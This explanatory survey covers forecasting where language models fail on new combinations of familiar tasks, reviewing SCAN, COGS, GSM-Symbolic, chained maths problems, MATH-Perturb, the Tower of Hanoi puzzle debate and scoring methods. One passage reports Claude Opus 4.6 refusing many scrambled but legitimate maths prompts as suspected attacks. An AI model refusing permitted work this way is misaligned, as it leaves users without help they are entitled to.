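# Predicting where language models will fail on new combinations of familiar tasks

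## What compositional failures are and what counts as predicting them

A language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. Developers mostly judge these models by their scores on fixed sets of problems, but people use them on other problems, many of which are new combinations of things the model already does well. Models fail on some of these combinations, and researchers have begun to ask whether they can predict which ones before running the model.

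In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) gave 18 two-step tasks to Llama 3 (3B), a small open model from Meta. One task was to add 100 to a number and double the result, so 922 becomes 1022 and then 2044. Some of the others were factual, such as going from a book to its author and then to the author's year of birth. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and a new input, and the model had to answer immediately. They also tested each step by itself. On every task, the model failed at least a fifth of the items for which it had both steps right, and on some tasks it failed all of them. Researchers call this share the compositionality gap. Across tasks, how often the model had both steps right did not correlate with how often it also got the combination right, so accuracy on the separate steps did not predict which tasks the model would fail.

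Supplying the intermediate answers does not always help. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a maths problem with two intermediate steps, each of which the small model Qwen3-8B solved in all eight attempts. When given the full problem and both intermediate answers, Qwen3-8B failed all eight attempts. A different model, gpt-oss-20b, solved the problem from the same material in six of eight attempts, so the material was sufficient.

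### Compositional generalisation and systematicity

Compositional generalisation means handling new combinations of parts that a model already handles separately. A compositional variant is a task made from a known one by recombining, chaining, lengthening or rewording its parts.

The debate behind these terms is older than language models. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that human language is systematic, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences is intrinsically tied to the ability to understand certain others. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They contrasted this with learning a language from an enormous phrase book, where a person can learn any one entry and not know the next. They called a mind with such patchy competence "punctate" and held that no such minds exist. They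 explained systematicity by arguing that people build sentences and thoughts out of reusable parts. If "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases and "loves" takes one on either side, anyone who knows the pattern can understand both sentences. A neural network has no such guarantee built in. Fodor and Pylyshyn did allow exceptions, such as idioms, as Vegner and colleagues note in their survey *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025).

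Systematicity in this original sense requires more than correct behaviour. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) imagine a language with exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A system that stored these sentences as a list would behave perfectly, but the list wouldn't explain why all four are on it. If a system applies one rule to the same parts every time, a forecaster who sees it succeed on aRb has good reason to expect success on bRa. If it might be using something like a list, any sentence could be missing, and the forecaster needs other information to locate the gaps.

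Researchers disagree about how many gaps remain. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), Griffiths, Lake and colleagues judged that networks are closer to people than ever, but acknowledged that small changes to an input can still change a network's behaviour in unexpected ways. Goodale and Mascarenhas re-examined a network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had trained in 2023 specifically to be compositional, and found that it struggled with rules slightly different from those in its training.

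### The SCAN benchmark

Much of the experimental work goes back to SCAN, a dataset introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017). It pairs each of 20,910 simple commands with a sequence of actions. The command "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, "jump around right" becomes RTURN JUMP repeated four times, and "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. The dataset uses 13 words and 6 actions, and every command has exactly one correct output.

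The interest lies in how Lake and Baroni divided the commands between training and testing. They trained recurrent networks, an older design that takes in a sentence word by word, and tried four kinds of division:

| Division | Training commands | Test commands | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% of all commands | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Length | Those needing up to 22 actions | Those needing 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
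| "Turn left" | "Turn left" alone, plus simple and combined commands for other actions | Combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "Jump" | "Jump" alone, plus simple and combined commands for other actions | Combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

The tests in the last two rows look alike, and a person would probably find them equally easy. Lake and Baroni explain the difference in results by noting that LTURN appears in the outputs of many other training commands, such as "walk left", whereas JUMP appears only as the output of "jump". Adding 8 combined "jump" commands to the training set raised accuracy on the remaining ones to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%.

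Even a network that did well on "turn left" got "jump right and turn left" wrong, although it got the longer command "jump right and turn left twice" right. Someone relying on human intuition would be unlikely to predict that the shorter command would fail.

Large language models can now do well on SCAN, given a suitable prompt. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) had a version of GPT-3 break each command into shorter ones and solve them in order. It scored 99.7% on the length division, compared with 16.2% under ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes out its reasoning before its answer. But in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026), small two-layer models trained only on SCAN still scored zero on the "jump" division. SCAN is therefore still useful for experiments on small networks,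 because the experimenter controls everything the network has seen. Some of the forecasts in later sections come from models trained on it.

A low score on a test like this may reflect a problem with the training data rather than the model. In Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen's related benchmark, *COGS* (2020), a model translates English sentences into logical formulas. Average accuracy was 96–99% on sentences that resembled the training examples (in-distribution) and 16–35% on sentences that differed from them in planned ways (out-of-distribution). In one of the easier cases, "hedgehog" is always a subject in training and an object in the test. In a harder one, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in training and then as subjects in the test. Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts argue in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks* (2025) that in the hard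 task they studied, the training data leave the intended answer ambiguous or even contradict it. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo reply in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) that this shows only that the task is harder, and they blame the small variety of phrase types in the training set. The dispute matters for forecasting because an error is weak evidence that a model failed to combine parts if the training data never settled what the right combination was.

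### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers (Llama-3.1-8B, a common research model, has 32). Each layer takes the vector at every token and adds something to it. The running vector at each token is called the residual stream. Researchers usually examine it to find out what information a model has available at some point in its computation.

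Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from some tokens to others. For example, if a model is asked what year *1984*'s author was born, information about the title has to reach the end of the question, where the answer will appear. Other components of the layer then work on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token, adds one token to the text and repeats the process.

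The number of layers limits how many operations the model can perform in sequence before it produces a token. A chain of thought loosens this limit because the model can write down an intermediate result and use it in later passes. Khandelwal and Pavlick saw a benefit of this kind on four of their tasks, where the compositionality gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a model of the same generation that reasons in writing first. The drop was smaller for DeepSeek's models, from 41% to 31%. OpenAI has not published how its two models differ, so the larger drop may have other causes too.

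### Forecasts and error detection

A forecast is a statement of which tasks a model will fail, fixed before anyone runs the model on them. Error detection means judging whether the model's answer to an input is wrong, either while the model is processing that input or afterwards. The two are easy to confuse because researchers often call both "predicting failure".

Some methods detect errors very early. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied responses that collapse into endless repetition. They used linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to the residual stream, to raise an alarm as the model wrote. On two of three models, the typical first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the repetition began. That leaves time to stop the response, but the model is already working on the input. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) raises the alarm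 sooner by applying a probe to the model's early internal state on a corrupted prompt, before the model has written anything. Flagging the riskiest 10% of prompts caught between 16% and 33% of all failures across five models, compared with about 10% for a random tenth. This helps identify which prompts need extra care, but it only works on prompts that have already been written.

A forecast can cover inputs that do not exist yet. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a developer who cannot afford to translate everything into Russian and wants to know which subjects the model will get wrong in that language. They measure the model's internal activity on a fact in English and on unrelated text in the other language, then use those measurements to forecast failures without translating the question.

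Forecasts also differ in the information they use. The table below orders them roughly by how close that information is to the failure, using the task of adding 100 and then doubling as an example.

| Information | What a forecaster could use for "add 100, then double" |
|---|---|
| Task description | The task has two arithmetic steps |
| Past scores | The model's accuracy on each step, or on similar two-step tasks |
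| Training objective | The model learned to predict likely text, so unusual answers may be harder |
| Architecture | The number of layers available before the answer |
| Training data | How often the two operations occurred together |
| Internal activity on the parts | The residual stream when the model only adds, and when it only doubles |
| Internal activity on the test input | The residual stream while the model works on the combined question |

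The last row is error detection. The order of the rows is a poor guide to how hard the information is to get. Anyone can look up how many layers an open model has, while the training data of most commercial models are secret. The boundary between forecasting and error detection is also not always sharp. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) ran each prompt five times and used those results, along with features of the prompts, to predict which prompts would produce failures over many more runs. Those failures had not yet been seen, but the model had already been run on the prompts, so this is a forecast only in a looser sense.

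### How to score a forecast

Some forecasts give a single number, such as 60% accuracy on a new task, and can be scored by how far that number is from the model's actual accuracy. Others rank individual questions by risk of failure and need a different measure. Suppose a forecaster assigns a risk to each of ten invented questions, and the model then gets three of them wrong.

| Question | Forecast risk | Length in words | Result |
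|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 31 | Wrong |
| B | 0.85 | 14 | Right |
| C | 0.80 | 27 | Wrong |
| D | 0.66 | 18 | Right |
| E | 0.61 | 12 | Right |
| F | 0.55 | 20 | Wrong |
| G | 0.40 | 22 | Right |
| H | 0.31 | 16 | Right |
| I | 0.22 | 24 | Right |
| J | 0.10 | 9 | Right |

ROC AUC is the chance that the forecast ranks a randomly chosen right answer as safer than a randomly chosen wrong one. Three wrong answers and seven right ones make 21 pairs. The wrong answer to question A has a higher forecast risk than all seven right answers, the one to C has a higher risk than six of them, and the one to F has a higher risk than four. So 17 of the 21 pairs are in the correct order, which gives an AUC of 0.81. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

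PR-AUC measures how well the forecast finds failures. Go down the list from the riskiest question and, at each failure, note what share of the questions so far were failures. At A the share is 1 of 1, at C it is 2 of 3, and at F it is 3 of 6. The average of the three is 0.72. On a large set of questions, guessing scores about the overall failure rate, which is 0.30 here. (On a set as small as this one luck counts for more, and random orderings would average 0.45.)

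ROC AUC and PR-AUC diverge when failures are rare. If the table had ten copies of each right answer, it would contain 70 right answers and still three wrong ones. ROC AUC would stay at 0.81, but PR-AUC would fall to 0.42, because a tester would have to go through 33 questions instead of six to find all three failures. A PR-AUC therefore means little without the failure rate.

A forecast also needs to beat simple baselines, not just chance. Ranking the same ten questions by word count alone, longest first, gives a ROC AUC of 0.90 and a PR-AUC of 0.87. The forecast did worse than this, so if it came from an elaborate theory of the model's internals, these results would give no reason to believe the theory. De Negri and colleagues encountered a real case in which a rule that checked only whether a response had reached the maximum length got an almost perfect ROC AUC, because every repeating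 response runs on to the limit. The rule could never give a warning because the response was already finished when it reached that limit.

Rarity is another simple baseline, as models may do worse on uncommon words and facts whether or not they have to combine anything. Average difficulty is also a baseline, since a forecast covering many languages could score well by rating every question as risky in the languages where the model is weaker, even if it couldn't identify which facts would fail in any of them. Lu and colleagues therefore ranked questions within each language separately. In their SCAN experiments, they also checked that command length and how often words occurred together in training did not explain the result. For their tests on full-size language models, they focused on questions whose parts the model could already answer, since otherwise a forecast might succeed merely by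 identifying facts the model lacked.

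## How much accuracy drops on rewritten and chained maths problems

School maths is convenient for studying these failures because researchers can change a problem in a controlled way and still know the right answer. Much of the work starts from GSM8K, a set of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems that need only the four basic arithmetic operations. By 2024 the best models got about 95% of its test questions right. Some of that success might have come from training on the questions, which are public, so researchers began to rewrite them. A forecaster would want to predict how far a model's accuracy will fall on the rewritten versions and which questions it will get wrong.

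### New numbers and extra steps

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates by replacing names and numbers with variables, subject to conditions such as divisions coming out whole. They filled in each template 50 times and gave the 5,000 questions to 25 models, along with eight solved examples. They also wrote versions with one or two extra clauses that add steps to the solution. In a question about the price of a phone call, for example, the first extra clause introduces a cheaper rate after 25 minutes and the second a discount on large bills. A final version adds a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The table gives the accuracy of five of the models in percent.

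| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

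Changing the names and numbers lowered most models' accuracy by a few points and GPT-4o's hardly at all. Adding steps lowered the smaller models' accuracy much more, but barely affected o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were matching questions to similar ones from training rather than reasoning formally. Other researchers have since tried to state this hypothesis precisely.

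The drops from new names and numbers may be partly noise, because each model's original score comes from only 100 questions. A model with an 80% chance of getting each question right will usually score between 72% and 88% on 100 questions. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, tested each model separately and found that only 3 of the 25 did significantly worse on the rewritten questions, while one did significantly better. Looking at the models together, they found weak evidence of an overall decline. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated the score on the original questions as exact. In a later version of their paper, they defended that choice but accepted that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions.

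The rewritten questions also contain harder arithmetic. One original question involves 62 toys, while its template uses between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often Phi-3.5-mini made mistakes when adding numbers of different lengths. They used this to calculate that it would get all three sums in the template right 82.1% of the time, compared with 86.6% if the numbers were closer to the original ones. The 4.5-point difference is close to the model's whole drop of 5.9 points. However, this is only one template, and the same calculation gave a difference of 0.8 points for Llama-3-8B.

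Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, examined the effect of number size across the whole dataset. They reran 20 of the open models and used a statistical method that allows for some templates being harder than others. Accuracy changed significantly for eight models. They then scored each question by adding the base-10 logarithms of its numbers, so a question containing 44 and 58 scores 3.4 and one containing 440 and 580 scores 5.4. After they adjusted for this score, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight.

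The other evidence points to different weaknesses in different models. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote code instead of doing the sums itself, which suggests that arithmetic was the problem. Gemma-2b's drop disappeared when the solved examples began by listing the known quantities, so it may have had trouble keeping track of what each number referred to. Writing code doesn't always help, though. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), a method that has the model write a program was the least robust to GSM-Symbolic's changes. A program does the arithmetic correctly, but it can still give the wrong answer if the model misunderstood the question.

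### Irrelevant clauses

Irrelevant clauses had a much larger effect, which Ivanova and colleagues found significant for all 25 models. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Seeing eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause made little difference to most models.

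Some of these are clear errors. A question about what Liam should pay now for school supplies includes the irrelevant fact that prices were 10% lower last year, and o1-preview took 10% off. Other questions are more ambiguous, such as how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. Two OpenAI models left out the donated items, and a person might do the same.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested how much this ambiguity matters. Apple, where Mirzadeh and most of the team worked, had not released the questions with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 GSM-Symbolic questions. Accuracy dropped by almost the same amount as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then checked the clauses and judged only 117 to be irrelevant. It kept one about a bulk discount that didn't apply to the quantity in the question, and rejected one saying that some of a basketball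 player's three-pointers had turned out to be two-pointers. On the 117 remaining questions, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no loss.

The original experiment also tested GPT-4o, which lost 32 points, so better models cannot be the whole explanation. The choice of questions must matter a great deal. One weakness of the check is that GPT-5.5 is itself a language model and might have rejected the very clauses that confuse language models. The result was the same when Claude Opus 4.6 checked the clauses and kept three times as many, but it could have made the same mistakes.

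### Chained problems

Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, joined GSM8K questions into 1,200 pairs in which solving the second question requires X, the answer to the first. In one pair, the first question is how many female unicorns live in the Scottish Highlands if a third of the world's 27 unicorns live there and two thirds of those are female. The answer is X = 6. The second question is how large Timothy's locker is if Peter's locker has a volume of X cubic inches, which is a quarter of Zack's, and Zack's is half of Timothy's. The answer is 48 cubic inches.

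They compared each model with a simple expectation. If a model gets a share S₁ of the first questions right and a share S₂ of the second questions right when it sees them separately, it should get S₁ × S₂ of the pairs right. A model that scores 90% on both would be expected to solve 81% of the pairs. The reasoning gap is the difference between this and the actual result:

Δ = S_comp − S₁ × S₂

The product assumes that success on one question is independent of success on the other. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) notes that without this assumption, only an upper limit holds, because a model can't get both answers right more often than it gets either one right in the same runs.

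Most models' accuracy on the chained problems was below the product of their accuracies on the two component questions. This gap was 2 to 12 times as large for cheaper models as for more expensive ones from the same family, although their GSM8K scores were often similar. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in maths, solved over 80% of the high-school competition problems in MATH but under 60% of the chained grade-school problems.

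Hosseini and colleagues found that most models did about as well on questions with one changed number as on the originals, so memorised test questions probably don't explain the drop on chained problems. Some models overlooked details in the first question because a second one followed it. Others solved the first question but failed the second, mostly when it depended on the first answer. An unrelated first question had little effect.

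Training can also make accuracy on GSM8K less predictive of accuracy on chained problems. When Hosseini and colleagues trained Gemma2 27B on GSM8K solutions, accuracy on both GSM8K and the chained pairs rose for the first 100 steps. By 400 steps, accuracy on GSM8K was still rising but accuracy on the pairs had fallen.

### Changing the method of solution

For *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), twelve PhD students edited 279 of the most difficult MATH problems in two ways, changing as little of the text as possible. The original solution method still works after a simple edit, but a hard edit makes the problem require a more advanced one. The table gives accuracy in percent for 5 of the 18 models tested.

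| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

The paper's headline result is that o1-mini scores 16.5 points lower on the hard edits than on the simple ones. The drop from the original problems to the hard edits is 15.8 points. Neither figure measures only brittleness, meaning a loss of accuracy on variants that need no new skill. The hard edits make the mathematics harder, so even a model that reasoned well at its own level might do worse on them.

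Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors per model and attributed about 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods or answers. For example, one original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from ten around a table sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the edited version, the three present in a fixed order and the second presenter must sit next to both of the others, which lowers the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the edited version right in half of 20 attempts, and in some of the wrong attempts it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

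### The "Illusion of Thinking" puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles whose size can be increased without changing the rules: Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing, Checker Jumping and Blocks World. The models had to write out every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

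On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Even when given the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, they failed at about the same size.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, Lawsen blamed the design of the experiment. One objection was that long solutions exceed output limits. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 disks but not 13. Most models, however, failed before nine disks, and an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this and argued that models were cutting their answers short, citing one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic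 Frameworks* (2025) retested puzzles of up to eight disks, found no truncated answers and concluded that token limits were not the main constraint.

Lawsen's objection to River Crossing is stronger. With the boat that Shojaee and colleagues used, puzzles with six or more pairs of people have no solution, yet the researchers counted every attempt at them as a failure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also criticised the use of unsolvable puzzles. Results from those puzzles are worthless as evidence about reasoning, but the lack of a solution doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs, where a solution exists.

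Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and in a small trial they nearly always succeeded. This is compatible with the original result, because the models could write the algorithm as code but could not reliably write out hundreds of moves one by one.

Accuracy fell much more suddenly than a constant error rate per move would predict. If a model solved 97% of five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves, and were equally likely to make a mistake at every move, it would solve about 78% of eight-disk puzzles, which take 255 moves, but the observed accuracy was close to zero.

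### The drops in 2026

Strong models have mostly stopped losing accuracy on altered grade-school problems. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change, at increasing strength, to the 100 questions from which GSM-Symbolic was built. Only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, had its accuracy collapse when the questions contained distracting material. Stronger models mostly stayed accurate when the wording or format changed.

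Larger drops remain on competition problems in unusual forms. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) took problems from AIME, an American high-school competition, and scrambled the text in 13 ways, such as reversing the words or mixing in a second problem. In most cases the prompt explained how to undo the scrambling. The average drop was 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B, both smaller open models. The benchmark scores only the final answer, so these drops include both failures to unscramble the text and failures to solve the problem.

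The averages hide large differences between similar changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth across the rows of a grid, but only 65% when it ran up and down the columns. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy dropped by an average of 52%, mainly because it refused to answer many of the scrambled prompts. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety training makes it treat these prompts as attempted attacks. A forecast based on the model's mathematical ability would not have included these refusals.

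Ordinary changes can also cause errors on hard problems. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) rephrased olympiad-style problems, renamed their variables and added distractions or typing errors, and lists cases where frontier models became less accurate. These are selected examples, so they show that such failures still occur but not how often.

### What the studies predicted

Most of these studies looked for a drop in accuracy and found one, but few predicted its size. Hosseini and colleagues' product is an exception, because anyone can calculate it before running a model on the pairs. It overestimated most models' accuracy on the pairs, and their GSM8K scores gave little indication of by how much. GPT-4o mini nearly matched GPT-4o on single questions, but its accuracy on pairs fell much further below the product. The product also gives only an overall accuracy for the test, not which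 pairs a model will fail.

The hard edits in *MATH-Perturb* come closer to a forecast about individual problems, since the annotators designed them so that the original method would no longer work. Based on the published accuracies for o1-mini, a forecaster who rated every hard edit as risky and every simple edit as safe would score a ROC AUC of 0.68 across the two sets. Within the hard set, this forecast can't distinguish the 219 problems that o1-mini solved from the 60 that it failed, because it rates them all as risky.

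Two other studies used information available from the question alone. GPT-5.5's labels in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* separated clauses that models could safely ignore from a group that caused many errors. Długosz and colleagues' measure of number size was associated with errors in four of the eight models they examined closely, but they fitted it to answers they had already collected and did not test it on new questions.

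The number of moves a puzzle takes roughly predicts failure within one type of puzzle, but not between types. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. Even within the Tower of Hanoi, it got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with 12. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had probably seen few of them. They think it is hard to tell which of two puzzles will be harder for a model without knowing what was in its training data.

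## Forecasts from past scores and from accuracy on the parts

The easiest forecasts to make require no access to a model's training data or internals. They use models' past scores, a written description of the new task, or the model's accuracy on each part of the task. They are the baselines for more elaborate methods.

### Filling the gaps in a table of scores

In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) collected 56,143 results from BIG-bench, a large set of tasks contributed by researchers. The results covered 313 tasks and 51 models from six families. They used a small neural network to predict each score from the model family, the model's size, the task and the number of solved examples in the prompt.

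The table gives its R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for. A perfect predictor gets 1, and always guessing the average gets 0. The last column shows a baseline that starts from the average score and adds one adjustment for the model and another for the task.

| Results withheld from the predictor | Neural network | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Random experiments | 0.95 | 0.71 |
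| Every result for some pairs of model family and task | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Every result for a group of families on a group of tasks | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Every result for the largest GPT-3 model | 0.70 | – |
| Every result for the largest PaLM model | 0.15 | – |

The first row is an easy test because a predictor trained on a model's scores on a task with one and three solved examples can estimate the score with two. The next two rows remove this help, but the predictor can still learn from similar tasks and similar families. Ye and colleagues found that some tasks on which models improve suddenly at a certain size were among the most predictable, probably because the training data included the same jump in other experiments. The predictor did much worse on models larger than any from the same family in its training data, and for PaLM it was little better than predicting the average.

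A more basic limitation of this method is that the predictor identifies each task only by a label, so it cannot forecast performance on a task, such as a new combination, that no model has attempted.

### Predicting a score from a description

A task can be described before it exists. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2026) built PRECOG, a set of 2,290 results from published papers. They paired each result with a description of the task and the experiment, leaving out the dataset's name and any scores. Language models then predicted the scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, from the descriptions alone, without seeing any test questions.

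GPT-5's forecasts of results from 2025 were off by 14.6 points on average, compared with 19.6 for Qwen3-32B, an open model, and 23.0 for always guessing the average. GPT-5's confidence was somewhat informative, as its error fell to 9.9 on the forecasts it was most confident about. Six graduate students and a professor, all specialists in the field, predicted 20 accuracies each and were off by 19.6 points on average. GPT-5's error on the same items was 13.6.

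Answers can leak in this kind of test because they are in published papers. When Park and colleagues tried GPT-5's built-in web search, it found about 70% of the source papers. They therefore ran a separate test on 79 results from new papers and excluded any forecast for which GPT-5 had found the source paper. The average error was 14.0 points, so leaked answers probably don't explain the main result.

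An error of 14 points is still larger than the drop most models showed when researchers changed the names and numbers in GSM8K questions. A forecaster might predict the difference between two versions of a task more accurately than either score, since some errors would cancel, but that would need its own test. These forecasts also predict accuracy on a whole dataset, but a developer often wants to know which questions will fail.

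### Rating what each question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, made forecasts for individual questions. They wrote instructions for rating a question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how much material it contains. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings on a sample agreed well with those of five people.

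They then ran 15 models on the questions and estimated each model's ability on each scale, defined as the level at which it gets half the questions right. A DeepSeek reasoning model with 14 billion parameters had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical GSM8K question requires levels of only 2, 1 and 0 on these scales, and the model got 90.5% of GSM8K right. Questions from a harder benchmark, OlymMATH Hard, require levels around 4 and sometimes 5, and the model got 13.3% right.

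Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical model for each language model to turn a question's ratings, along with a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, into a probability of success. Its ROC AUC averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks withheld from its training and 0.75 on whole withheld benchmarks. They also fine-tuned a version of Llama to predict success from the text of a question. It did equally well on familiar tasks, but its AUC fell to 0.79 on new ones. According to their 2025 preprint, training the Llama predictor took 300 hours on one graphics processor for each language model, while training the statistical model took four seconds on a laptop chip.

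The AUC of 0.84 is less impressive than it looks because the benchmarks varied widely in difficulty. GPT-4o got 27% right on a chemistry benchmark and 99% on one about calculating dates, so a forecaster could do much better than chance just by knowing which benchmark a question came from. Results on the withheld benchmarks better indicate how the method would do on new tasks. On those, the AUC fell most for reasoning models, by 0.05 to 0.11.

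Other researchers have since adapted the ratings. *Scales++* (2025) uses them to choose small sets of test questions to stand in for a whole benchmark. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) ties the levels to human performance by estimating what share of the world's population would get each question right. If a tenth as many people could answer correctly at each successive level, a question that one person in a thousand could answer would be at level 3. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends the approach to cover what models tend to do as well as what they can do.

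The scale that measures how much material a question contains matters most for combinations. Zhou and colleagues' preprint describes an exercise of ten simple additions that counts as correct only if all ten answers are right. Each addition is no harder than it would be alone, but there are ten chances to make a mistake.

### Multiplying the accuracy of the steps

Anyone who knows a model's accuracy on one addition can estimate its accuracy on the exercise. Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and a mistake in one step makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely. The chance of getting the first two steps right is then p × p, and the chance of getting all n right is

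P(all correct) = pⁿ

At 95% accuracy per step, the forecast for ten steps is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If the steps have different accuracies, the forecast is the product of those accuracies. Hosseini and colleagues used the two-step version of this product for chained maths problems.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to about half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
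| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 693 |

Small differences in per-step accuracy become large differences in success on long tasks. Two models that score 99% and 99.9% on a short test look almost the same, but the second could complete tasks ten times as long. A forecaster therefore needs to measure per-step accuracy very precisely. A score of 99 correct answers out of 100 is consistent with a true accuracy of 97% or 99.8%, and over 100 steps these give success rates of about 5% and 82%.

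The formula pⁿ can also give an estimate that is too low or too high. If a model gets every step right on 95% of problems and every step wrong on the rest, its accuracy is 95% both per step and on the whole task, however many steps there are, so pⁿ is too low. Real mistakes may cluster like this to some extent, for example when a model misreads a question. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes will also do better than pⁿ, but it will do worse if combining the steps makes each one harder.

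### Multiplication and long tasks

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, studied how errors build up in multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. They drew each problem as a computation graph, in which every intermediate result is a point and arrows show which results it depends on. For example, the school method for 7 × 49 starts with multiplying 7 by 9 to get 63, writing down the 3 and carrying the 6. The next steps are multiplying 7 by 4 to get 28, adding the 6 to get 34, and writing 34 in front of the 3 to get 343. The graph's depth is the length of its longest chain of dependent steps, and its width reflects how many results the solver must track at once.

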